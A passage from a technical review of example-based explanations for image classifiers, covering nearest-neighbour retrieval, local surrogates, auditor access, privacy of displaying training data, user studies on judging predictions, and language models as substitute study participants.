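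Thasarathan and colleagues also trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on each network and looked for vectors that matched the shared concepts, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. They found matches for 38 per cent of the shared concepts in the ViT classifier, 26 per cent in DINOv2 and 23 per cent in SigLIP. They conclude that joint training finds concepts that may not emerge from a single network. But Fel, Lubana and colleagues found that two runs of an ordinary autoencoder on the same network can also produce very different vectors. Without a comparison between two such runs, we cannot tell how much of the mismatch comes from the joint training.

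The pressure to share features is a drawback when explaining one classifier, because a feature that only this classifier uses does little to reduce the total error. Still, a few concepts were active only for DINOv2, including lines that converge in the distance and tilted views. Thasarathan and colleagues measure a concept's importance by how much it adds to the reconstruction, not by its effect on a class score.

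### Retrieval with a substitute encoder

If a classifier returns only labels, neighbours found with an open encoder such as DINOv2 can't show why it chose a label, even though they usually look sensible. Suppose two closed classifiers both label a photograph "basketball", one because of the ball and the other because of the jerseys. A search with DINOv2 returns the same neighbours for both, so it necessarily fails the model randomization test.

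Restricting the search to images with the same predicted label adds very little. It makes the display more convincing by removing neighbours that contradict the prediction, but DINOv2 alone still determines the order of the remaining images.

The best argument for using another encoder as a substitute is that different image networks find some of the same nearest neighbours, so its results may resemble the closed classifier's. But the overlap with this classifier is unknown, and nobody can measure it without the classifier's activations.

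A user can at least send the retrieved images to the closed classifier. If it gives an image a different label from the query, that image is a poor explanation for the prediction, however similar it looks. If it gives all the images the query's label with similar probabilities, that is only weak evidence that they explain the prediction, because images can get the same scores for different reasons. It is more accurate to present such images as similar according to DINOv2 than as the cases the classifier based its decision on.

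### Local surrogates

Another approach uses the closed classifier's outputs to decide which features should count in the search. In *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, Nugent and Cunningham (2005) do this with a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the closed one near a single query. They implemented it for models that predict a number, but a class score would work the same way.

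The program changes the query's features one at a time to create artificial cases, gets the closed model's prediction for each, and fits a linear model to the results. Artificial cases closer to the query count for more in the fit. The size of each coefficient becomes that feature's weight in a nearest-neighbour search through the real training cases.

Suppose case C1 differs from the query by 1 in the first feature and 2 in the second, while C2 differs by 3 and 1. Without weights, C1 is nearer, at 2.24 compared with 3.16. If the surrogate's coefficients are 0.1 and 2, the weighted distances are 4.00 for C1 and 2.02 for C2, so the search returns C2. COLE also weights features by their effect on the score, but it gets the weights from inside the network.

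The surrogate has to be local because a feature's effect can vary between cases. Nugent and Cunningham use the example of a network that predicts a person's blood alcohol after they stop drinking. The level first rises and then falls, so the coefficient for time should be positive early on and negative later. A single linear model for all cases would get at least one of these signs wrong.

Local surrogates need only the model's predictions, and the user sees a real case instead of the linear model. Nugent and Cunningham argue that this avoids a problem with using rules or decision trees as explanations, which must become more complicated to imitate a complicated model. They cite a study in which such an explanation kept only 60 per cent of the improvement a more complex model had achieved.

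However, a poor surrogate leads to a poor choice of case. If the artificial cases are too far from the query, the linear model averages over regions where the classifier behaves differently. If the features interact, changing one at a time will miss the interaction. Poché and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for inputs with many features or for explaining many queries, because it needs new artificial data for each query. The limit on features rules out most work with raw pixels.

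An adversary can also exploit black-box explanation methods to produce misleading explanations of harmful decisions, as in research cited by Casper and colleagues. Even without such manipulation, a surrogate describes only how the output responds to changes in the input, so two networks with the same outputs around a query get the same surrogate, although they may represent the query quite differently.

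### What suppliers expose and what auditors ask for

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third parties often have only black-box access to the largest commercial AI models, meaning they can send inputs and receive outputs, and even this is at the developer's discretion. The paper describes access to model internals and training data as "highly limited". It covers general-purpose models, so a company that sells a medical image classifier may offer more or less access.

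Papers use the term "grey-box" access differently. For Casper and colleagues, it can include the activations of inner neurons, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the term similarly. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a typical grey-box investigator is a company that uses someone else's model and has its logs and settings but not its weights or training data. The first kind of access allows a neighbour search on the classifier's activations. The second may provide only predictions, as in the table's second row.

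Casper and colleagues ask for white-box access and for "outside-the-box" access, which includes the training data, code and documentation. Their main argument about explanations is that black-box methods often fail to identify which features caused a decision. They suggest protecting the developer's secrets by letting auditors run their own analyses on the developer's servers without copying the weights. Auditors could first develop these analyses on a mock model with mock data. For more flexible access, they could work on the developer's premises.

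*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access should be the minimum, because an audit of outputs works for any kind of model and is guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. This minimum is compatible with requiring access to activations for some questions, since an auditor who can establish what a classifier does from its outputs may still need its activations to find out which images it represents alike.

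The benefit of access to a model's internals depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks to audit other small classifiers. When these networks estimated the gap in average predictions between two groups of people, access to the hidden layers reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03.

The second task was to detect a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The auditing network did no better than chance when it saw only the predicted label, however much data it had. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its performance rose by 0.08 on average when it saw the score before it was converted into a label, by another 0.06 with the last hidden layer, and by another 0.05 with the first hidden layer. These classifiers had only five input features, so the figures may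 not apply to image networks.

A supplier could deceive an auditor in the same way with examples. It could show neighbours that make its classifier look good, such as clear photographs of the right class, and hide a mislabelled one that was closer to the query. An auditor who sees only the prediction and the chosen neighbours can't check this, because repeating the search requires the activation vectors of the query and the whole reference set.

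### Showing people the training data

A nearest-neighbour explanation displays a stored case, which may be another person's scan or medical record. In the pneumonia network, the nearest training patient's label shows whether that patient died. Even with the name removed, a relative or colleague might recognise the patient from an unusual combination of age, illness and treatment. The display also reveals that the person's data was in the reference set, which is sensitive if every patient in that set has the same disease.

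Repeated queries make this worse. If each query returns three records, somebody could in principle collect all 9,000 records in a reference set by making 3,000 well-chosen queries. Goyal and colleagues note that attackers can use ordinary access to a model's predictions to extract training data, but a neighbour display shows the records without an attack. Limiting the number of queries slows this down but does not protect the first person whose record appears.

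Prototypes expose fewer people, but a medoid is still a real case, and every user sees it. MMD-critic's criticisms may be the most sensitive, because the method can select people for being unusual.

Avoiding these risks can conflict with the interests of the person the decision affects. Casper and colleagues note that people harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation in some jurisdictions, such as the European Union. If a bank explained a refused loan by showing a similar applicant's file, it would help the person it refused but reveal the other applicant's information.

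A licence to train on a photograph may not include permission to display it. The developer may also keep the training set secret for commercial reasons, or may not know everything in it. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content in widely used datasets, so displaying neighbours automatically could expose users to such images.

One solution is to use a reference set separate from the training set. The supplier can run public images, or images from people who have agreed to their use, through the classifier and search the resulting activation vectors. The neighbours are still specific to the classifier, because its activations determine the ranking. But this reference set can't reveal problems in the training data, such as the sixes labelled "0" that Keane and Kenny found or the near-duplicate photographs in the drone experiment. A supplier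 could therefore show users the reference images and let only auditors or its own staff search the training set.

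## What people can do with the examples they are shown

Showing someone else's scan or photograph is easier to justify if it helps the viewer. In most user studies of examples, participants see an input, the classifier's prediction and a few examples, then decide whether the prediction is right. Other studies measure how helpful people find an explanation, or test whether they make better decisions with a model's advice or notice faults in the model or its data.

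### How acceptance can look like good judgement

Someone who accepts every prediction is right exactly as often as the classifier. An explanation can therefore raise people's accuracy just by making them more willing to accept predictions. Let c be the share of predictions that are right, a the share of right predictions that people accept, and b the share of wrong predictions that they accept. Then

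accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × (1 − b)

Suppose people accept 80 per cent of right predictions and 50 per cent of wrong ones, and examples raise both figures by 10 points. People are no better at telling right from wrong, but their accuracy can still change:

| Share of predictions that are right | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77% | 85% |
| 50% | 65% | 65% |
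| 33% | 60% | 57% |

The same examples look useful, useless or harmful depending on the mix of correct and wrong predictions. The difference a − b is a better measure of judgement, and it is 30 points for every mix. The mix matters because researchers usually show people far more errors than the classifier makes in normal use.

### Neighbours that make errors seem less wrong

The first tests of COLE's neighbours on people used handwritten digits. Kenny, Quinn and Keane showed people 30 classifications by a network trained on MNIST. Six were wrong, a much higher share than in normal use, where the network was about 99 per cent accurate. Seeing the neighbours made the errors seem more correct to people but did not change their trust in the system.

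Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, followed this up with two experiments on 349 people recruited online. Participants rated how correct each classification was, from 1 (strongly disagree that it was correct) to 5 (strongly agree). Some saw the digit's three nearest neighbours, and others saw three unrelated digits with their labels, so that the displays looked similar. Each person saw one of several error rates:

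| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 165 | 184 |
| Error rates | 3, 30 or 60% | 4, 12, 20 or 28% |
| Average rating of errors with neighbours | 1.82 | 1.40 |
| Average rating of errors without neighbours | 1.62 | 1.24 |

Neighbours had almost no effect on how people rated correct classifications. Their effect on ratings of errors was statistically significant but small, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variance in the first experiment and 5 per cent in the second. People still rated the errors as clearly incorrect.

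People may have given the higher ratings because the neighbours helped them understand the errors, not because the neighbours misled them. One of the errors was the "6" that the network classified as a "0" because of mislabelled training images. A person who sees those images learns why the network made the error, and may rate it slightly better for that reason. A correctness scale can't distinguish this from a higher rating given because the person thought the answer was right.

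Errors also seemed more correct to people who saw more of them. Their average rating of the errors was 1.23 at an error rate of 3 per cent, 1.93 at 30 per cent and 1.99 at 60 per cent. But 3 per cent of 30 classifications is about one error per person, so the low rating could partly reflect which errors people in that group happened to see.

In both experiments, people's trust depended on the error rate rather than on the neighbours they were shown. In the first, trust was much lower at a 30 per cent error rate than at 3 per cent, and about the same at 60 per cent as at 30. In the second, people who saw a 4 per cent error rate had the most confidence in the system.

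### Judging characters that people can't read

Everyone in those experiments could read the digits without help. For Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, 96 English speakers also judged digits in Kannada, a script used in the Indian state of Karnataka. Participants first saw an average image of each digit. They then rated 21 classifications in each script, 12 right and 9 wrong, always with three neighbours. A rating of 4 or 5 counted as accepting the classification, and a rating of 1 or 2 as rejecting it:

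| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Right classifications accepted | almost 100% | 90% |
| Errors rejected | 77% | 43% |
| Average correctness rating of errors | 2.15 | 3.15 |

People leaned slightly towards accepting the Kannada errors, on a scale where 3 is neutral. They spent about 15 seconds per error in both scripts.

Ford and Keane conclude that the neighbours did not help people find errors in the unfamiliar script. The study can't establish this, because nobody judged the digits without neighbours, and people might have found even fewer errors that way. The results do show that three neighbours are no substitute for knowing the script. Someone who doesn't know how much a Kannada "3" varies can't tell whether a difference between the query and its neighbours matters.

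### Typical images instead of close ones

For people who don't know the classes, typical images may be more useful than close ones. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested this with a method that chooses three images from the predicted class as follows:

1. Find the regions of the image that matter most for the class. The method does this with LIME, which measures how a prediction changes when parts of an image are altered, and SAGE, which estimates a region's importance across many images.
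2. Compute the class's prototype, here an artificial image in which every pixel has the median value for that class.
3. Rank the training images of the class by how closely they match the prototype in the important regions, and show the top three.

The ranking minimises

Σ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

where N is a training image, P is the prototype and each Mᵢ is a mask that keeps one important region and sets all other pixels to zero. The query does not appear in this formula. It affects the ranking through its predicted class, so the selected images are more like prototypes than nearest neighbours. They were in fact further from the query than COLE's neighbours and closer to the prototype.

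Ford and Keane randomly assigned 98 people to one of the two methods and showed them 36 Kannada classifications, half of them wrong:

| | COLE's neighbours | Typical images |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 65% | **70%** |
| Judgements that were wrong | 21% | **17%** |
| Average correctness rating of errors | 2.83 | **2.49** |
| Average correctness rating of right classifications | 4.35 | 4.33 |
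| Seconds per classification | 15.7 | **12.9** |

The gain of 5 percentage points is about two classifications out of 36, or 0.4 standard deviations. People rated the errors lower but the correct classifications almost the same, so the gain reflects better judgement rather than a general tendency to reject. As before, there was no group without examples.

Typical images of the predicted class can help someone decide whether to accept a prediction. If the network classifies a "6" as a "0", typical zeros make the error obvious. But they would not include the sixes labelled "0" that caused it, because those sixes are far from the typical zero. Someone repairing the network needs to see the training images close to the misclassified one.

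Median images also work best for centred digits of similar size. The median of thousands of photographs of dogs in different poses would be a blur.

### Neighbours and heat maps on photographs

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared neighbours with heat maps. In the study, 320 people judged whether a ResNet-34 had labelled photographs correctly. About half saw photographs from everyday ImageNet classes, and the rest saw photographs from Stanford Dogs, which has 120 breeds.

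Everyone saw the photograph, the predicted label and the network's confidence. Before each question, they also saw a definition of the predicted class and three typical training images. One group received nothing else. Another also saw the query's three nearest neighbours within the predicted class, by Euclidean distance at the last convolutional layer. The remaining groups saw one of three heat maps:

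- GradCAM, which uses gradients and activations at the last convolutional layer.
- Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that most increase the network's confidence.
- A salient-object map from a separate network, which highlights the most noticeable object and contains no information about the classifier.

A third of the test images were ordinary photographs that the network had classified correctly, a third were ordinary photographs that it had misclassified, and a third were adversarial examples that it had also misclassified. These are the average shares of right judgements:

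| Explanation | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | **61.7%** |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object map | 72.1% | **61.7%** |
| Three neighbours | **76.1%** | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people judged whether the network's predictions were correct significantly better with neighbours than with GradCAM or the salient-object map. Two thirds of the predictions were wrong, so accepting more of them indiscriminately would have lowered accuracy. The neighbours must have helped people distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. In one example, the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", and the nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. Neighbours also helped people confirm correct labels for partly hidden objects.

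On Stanford Dogs, people did significantly worse when shown nearest neighbours than when given no explanation. The nearest images of the wrong breed can look almost identical to the query, as with a mountain dog and a Gordon setter. For adversarial images of dogs, every kind of explanation tended to make people agree with the wrong label.

Yet when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in the full dataset, people shown neighbours did best on the same breeds, with 82.9 per cent of their answers correct. A rule that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 0.5 was right 81.1 per cent of the time, and people shown heat maps or no explanation did worse than the rule.

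Nguyen and colleagues found that people who saw explanations generally accepted more of the network's labels, which could explain both results. The network correctly labels more than 70 per cent of ordinary dog photographs, so accepting more labels raises people's accuracy on those photographs, but lowers it when two thirds of the labels are wrong. The two calculations also used different images, which may have contributed to the results.

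The salient-object map is a useful control because it would be the same for any classifier. People did about as well with it as with GradCAM, so accuracy on this task is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. The study had no such control for the neighbours. Lorikeets retrieved by an unrelated encoder would also have shown people what lorikeets look like, and might have helped just as much.

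A small follow-up tested 11 machine-learning researchers on ImageNet. The six who saw neighbours were right 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with 68.0 per cent for the five who saw GradCAM. The result agrees with the main study, but the group was too small to add much evidence.

### Marking the parts that match

A whole photograph doesn't show which part of it resembles the query. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) presents two classifiers whose explanations mark the matching parts. Both start with the 50 training images nearest to the query by cosine similarity and divide the query and each training image into 49 patches. They match the query's patches with those of each training image, rank the 50 images by the similarity of their five best pairs, and take a vote among the top 20. The user sees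 up to five images from the winning class, with the five pairs marked.

The two classifiers match patches differently. EMD-Corr compares all the patches, then solves an optimisation problem to find the best overall matching. CHM-Corr uses a separate network to find each patch's counterpart, then measures how similar the two are.

In both classifiers, the marked pairs help determine the prediction, whereas the neighbours in the 2021 study explained a network that didn't use them. On ImageNet, the two classifiers were slightly less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50, at 74.9 and 74.4 per cent compared with 76.1 per cent. They were more accurate on photographs with a patch designed to make a network classify them as toasters, at 59.4 and 59.9 per cent compared with 55.0 per cent.

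The user study had 354 participants for ImageNet and 355 for birds, or about 60 for each explanation. For each classifier, the researchers drew from 300 correct and 300 incorrect predictions, so accepting more of both equally would not change participants' accuracy. People judged predictions more accurately with marked neighbours than with those of an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier. Of all the explanations, marked neighbours best helped people reject incorrect predictions. People and classifiers working together were more accurate than either alone.

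Some of the difference may come from the classifiers themselves, because each had its own test images and one classifier's mistakes may have been easier to spot. The study also compared the marked neighbours with the same neighbours unmarked, which isolates the effect of marking.

### Showing other likely classes

Showing neighbours only from the predicted class can make a wrong label look convincing, as it did for dogs. *PCNN* (2023) instead shows one neighbour from each of several classes that the classifier scores highly. If the bird in the query looks more like the neighbour from another species, the user has a reason to reject the predicted label.

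The study tested this on 600 photographs of birds, half of them misclassified. Each participant judged 30 photographs, each shown beside five neighbours. One group saw neighbours only from the predicted species, while the other saw neighbours from different likely species. Participants did not see the classifier's confidence, because it could have influenced their answers. The study reports that neighbours from several likely species improved participants' accuracy.

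The difference between everyday objects and similar species also appears in *ProDG* (2026), which explains predictions with generated prototypes. Participants saw two explanations for an image, one based on the classes that the network favoured and the other on random classes, and chose the better match. They did significantly better than chance on ImageNet but less well on birds. This task is easier than judging a prediction, because people can match a photograph of a dog with parts of dogs rather than parts of ships without knowing whether the network got the breed right.

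### Why liking an explanation is not understanding it

Asking people which explanation they prefer is quicker than testing their judgement, but the answers can be misleading. In the 2022 study, Ford and Keane asked people to rate the neighbours' helpfulness from 1 to 5. For errors, the average rating was 3.71 for Kannada digits and 3.49 for familiar ones, although people caught far fewer of the Kannada errors. In both scripts, they rated neighbours as more helpful for correct classifications than for errors. They may have given higher ratings when the task felt easy.

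Ratings can also fail to reflect a real improvement. In the 2025 study, typical images helped people find errors, but people rated them no more helpful than COLE's neighbours, and trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two kinds of example. Ford and Keane suggest this could be an advantage, because people whose judgement improves without their trust increasing may be less likely to rely too heavily on a system they don't fully understand.

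People may also like an explanation because it is persuasive. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes an experiment from 2000 that compared 21 ways of explaining a film recommendation. Explanations based on nearest neighbours made people most willing to see the film. That is useful to a company selling tickets, but it doesn't show whether people understood the recommendation or enjoyed the film.

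Examples are especially likely to be popular even when they don't help people understand the classifier, because photographs are familiar and take no training to read. People might like neighbours found by comparing raw pixels just as much, although these don't depend on the classifier. To measure understanding, researchers have to give people a task that requires it, such as predicting how the model will respond to a new image, as Borowski and colleagues did for single channels.

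### Making decisions with a model's advice

People often make the decision themselves and use the model's prediction as advice, so they have to work out when to follow it. Valerie Chen, Liao and colleagues studied this in 2023 with two tasks, one based on census data and the other on short biographies. They compared explanations that used examples or highlighted features with a control condition.

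According to Kenny and colleagues, examples were the only kind of explanation that improved people's overall performance in either task. For the census data, people did best with examples, followed by the control and then highlighted features. For the biographies, examples again came first, followed by highlighted features and then the control.

Kenny and colleagues say that people in the control condition received no AI advice. If so, the gain over the control reflects both the advice and the examples. Comparing examples with highlighted features better isolates the effect of the explanation type, because people received advice in both cases.

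Examples may have an advantage over highlighted features here because they come with recorded outcomes. If a similar person in the census data had a different outcome from the one the model predicted, the user has a reason to doubt the prediction. Highlighted features show what the prediction depended on but give the user no outcome to compare it with.

### Doctors and unreliable predictions

Doctors showed a similar pattern in a study of heartbeat classification. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) tested 11 physicians and three final-year medical students. The study's network sorted single beats from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, into one normal and three abnormal classes. It was 98.3 per cent accurate overall but only about 70 per cent on two rare classes.

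The researchers built an interface that finds the 50 nearest training beats by Euclidean distance at the last hidden layer. It shows a bar chart of their labels and a row of dots, one per neighbour, ordered by similarity. Users can select any group of dots to see those beats overlaid. The neighbours are consistent if the curves nearly coincide. If the curves vary widely, the network has grouped different shapes together.

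For comparison, the participants also used a display with the predicted class, its probability and the segments of the beat that LIME rated as most important. A third version combined the neighbours with an editor for stretching, compressing, amplifying or damping parts of the beat. Everyone used all three and judged 12 beats with each, of which the network had misclassified four. The table shows how often they agreed with the prediction:

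| | Highlighted segments | Neighbours | Neighbours and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions | 64% | **70%** | 67% |
| Wrong predictions | 73% | **48%** | 50% |

Agreement was 9 points higher for wrong predictions than for right ones when people saw highlighted segments, but 22 points lower when they saw neighbours. The neighbours therefore seem to have improved people's judgement rather than just making them more sceptical.

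However, there were only 56 judgements of wrong predictions for each version, and agreement varied a lot between participants. People who did not agree with a wrong prediction often wanted more information about the patient, which is a good response to an unreliable prediction even if they had not identified the error.

It is also unclear which part of the display helped. A doctor could learn from the bar chart alone that 30 neighbours had one label and 20 had another, and no version showed the chart without the beats. The participants' comments suggest that the beats mattered. One participant saw that most neighbours of the query beat were normal, but that these had a small bump called a P-wave, which the query beat lacked. The participant chose the minority label, which was correct. When shown the highlighted segments, seven of the 14 participants leaned towards the correct class at first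 but then found reasons to accept the network's wrong one.

### Finding faults that nobody suspects

Neighbours can also help people notice problems in the data. In the heartbeat study, some neighbours looked almost the same but had different labels, and participants asked how the beats had been labelled. The people who labelled each beat had also seen the beats before and after it, while the network received only the single beat. Participants would probably not have asked this question if they had been shown a list of important segments instead.

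Participants also failed to recognise a shortage of training examples. Beats of one abnormal class made up only 2.7 per cent of the training data, so there were often too few similar beats to fill the list of neighbours. Participants could see that the neighbours looked wrong but did not think of this cause, though they understood it as soon as the researchers explained it. The researchers therefore suggest telling users what the training data contains before they start.

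Ten participants used the editor to test their suspicions. One thought the network had classified a beat as abnormal because it was narrow, and expected that stretching it would make the neighbours more normal, which it did. The medical students more often had no idea what to test, and agreement with the predictions hardly changed.

People can sometimes see the cause of an error in the neighbours. Nguyen and colleagues show a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat, that a nearest-neighbour classifier labelled "parachute". Its nearest neighbours were photographs of parachutes against a blue sky with clouds, like the sky behind the ibex. Most people would guess that the background caused the error.

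An example chosen for its clarity doesn't show how often people would find a shortcut on their own. Achtibat and colleagues found that people could use concept heat maps and examples to recognise the influence of a black border, but the researchers had asked specifically about the border, a hint that someone checking a new classifier would not have. In a fair test, people would not be told what the shortcut is, and some classifiers would have none, to measure how often people report a shortcut that isn't there.

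### Language models as stand-ins for participants

User studies are slow and expensive, so Kenny and colleagues tested whether language models that accept text and images could take the place of participants. They adapted five earlier studies and gave 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, much the same information as the original participants. For each model, they ranked the explanations by its average results and compared this ranking with the human one. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse:

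| What the study measured | What it compared | Average rank correlation | Models with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to make predictions | 3 kinds of explanation | 0.71 | 13 of 14 |
| Decisions with a model's advice | 3 conditions | 0.67 | 14 of 14 |
| Willingness to see a film | 6 kinds of explanation | 0.76 | 14 of 14 |
| Improving a classifier | 3 kinds of explanation | 0.57 | 12 of 14 |
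| Willingness to act on advice about a refused loan | 200 plans | 0.51 | 14 of 14 |

The second row shows the census task from Chen, Liao and colleagues. Each language model judged 416 cases in each of three conditions: without advice, with advice and highlighted features, and with advice and two nearest neighbours. Four of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because three conditions have only six possible orders, and three of those correlate positively with the human order. A model that ranked the conditions at random would get a positive correlation half the time. A correlation of 0.5 means that the model swapped two neighbouring conditions, which could be the pair a researcher wants to compare. It is still unlikely that all 14 models would get a positive correlation by chance, but models trained on similar data may make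 similar mistakes.

Small differences between explanations are the hardest for a language model to reproduce. Suppose people judge 70 per cent of predictions correctly with one explanation and 65 per cent with another. If the model scores 10 points higher than people with the first and 12 points higher with the second, it gets 80 and 77 per cent, and the order is the same. If it scores 16 points higher with the second, it gets 80 and 81 per cent, and the order is reversed. The gap between typical images and COLE's neighbours was also 5 points.

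Kenny and colleagues left the version with biographies out of their main results because the language models were so accurate without advice that explanations had little room to help. Their uncertainty estimates include variation in the models' answers, but they treated the human rankings as exact, even though some came from small differences between groups.

Collecting more answers from a language model does not solve these problems. With 100 answers, the models recovered on average 93 per cent of the pairwise comparisons they produced with all their answers. This measures how consistent a model is with itself, not how well it matches people.

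Most studies of image classifiers ask participants to judge a photograph with the help of neighbours, but none of the five tasks asked a language model to do this. A language model may also recognise a Gordon setter or a Kannada digit that would confuse most participants, and so would not face the difficulty that the explanation is supposed to address. Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models alongside existing measures to compare explanations, then testing the most promising on people.
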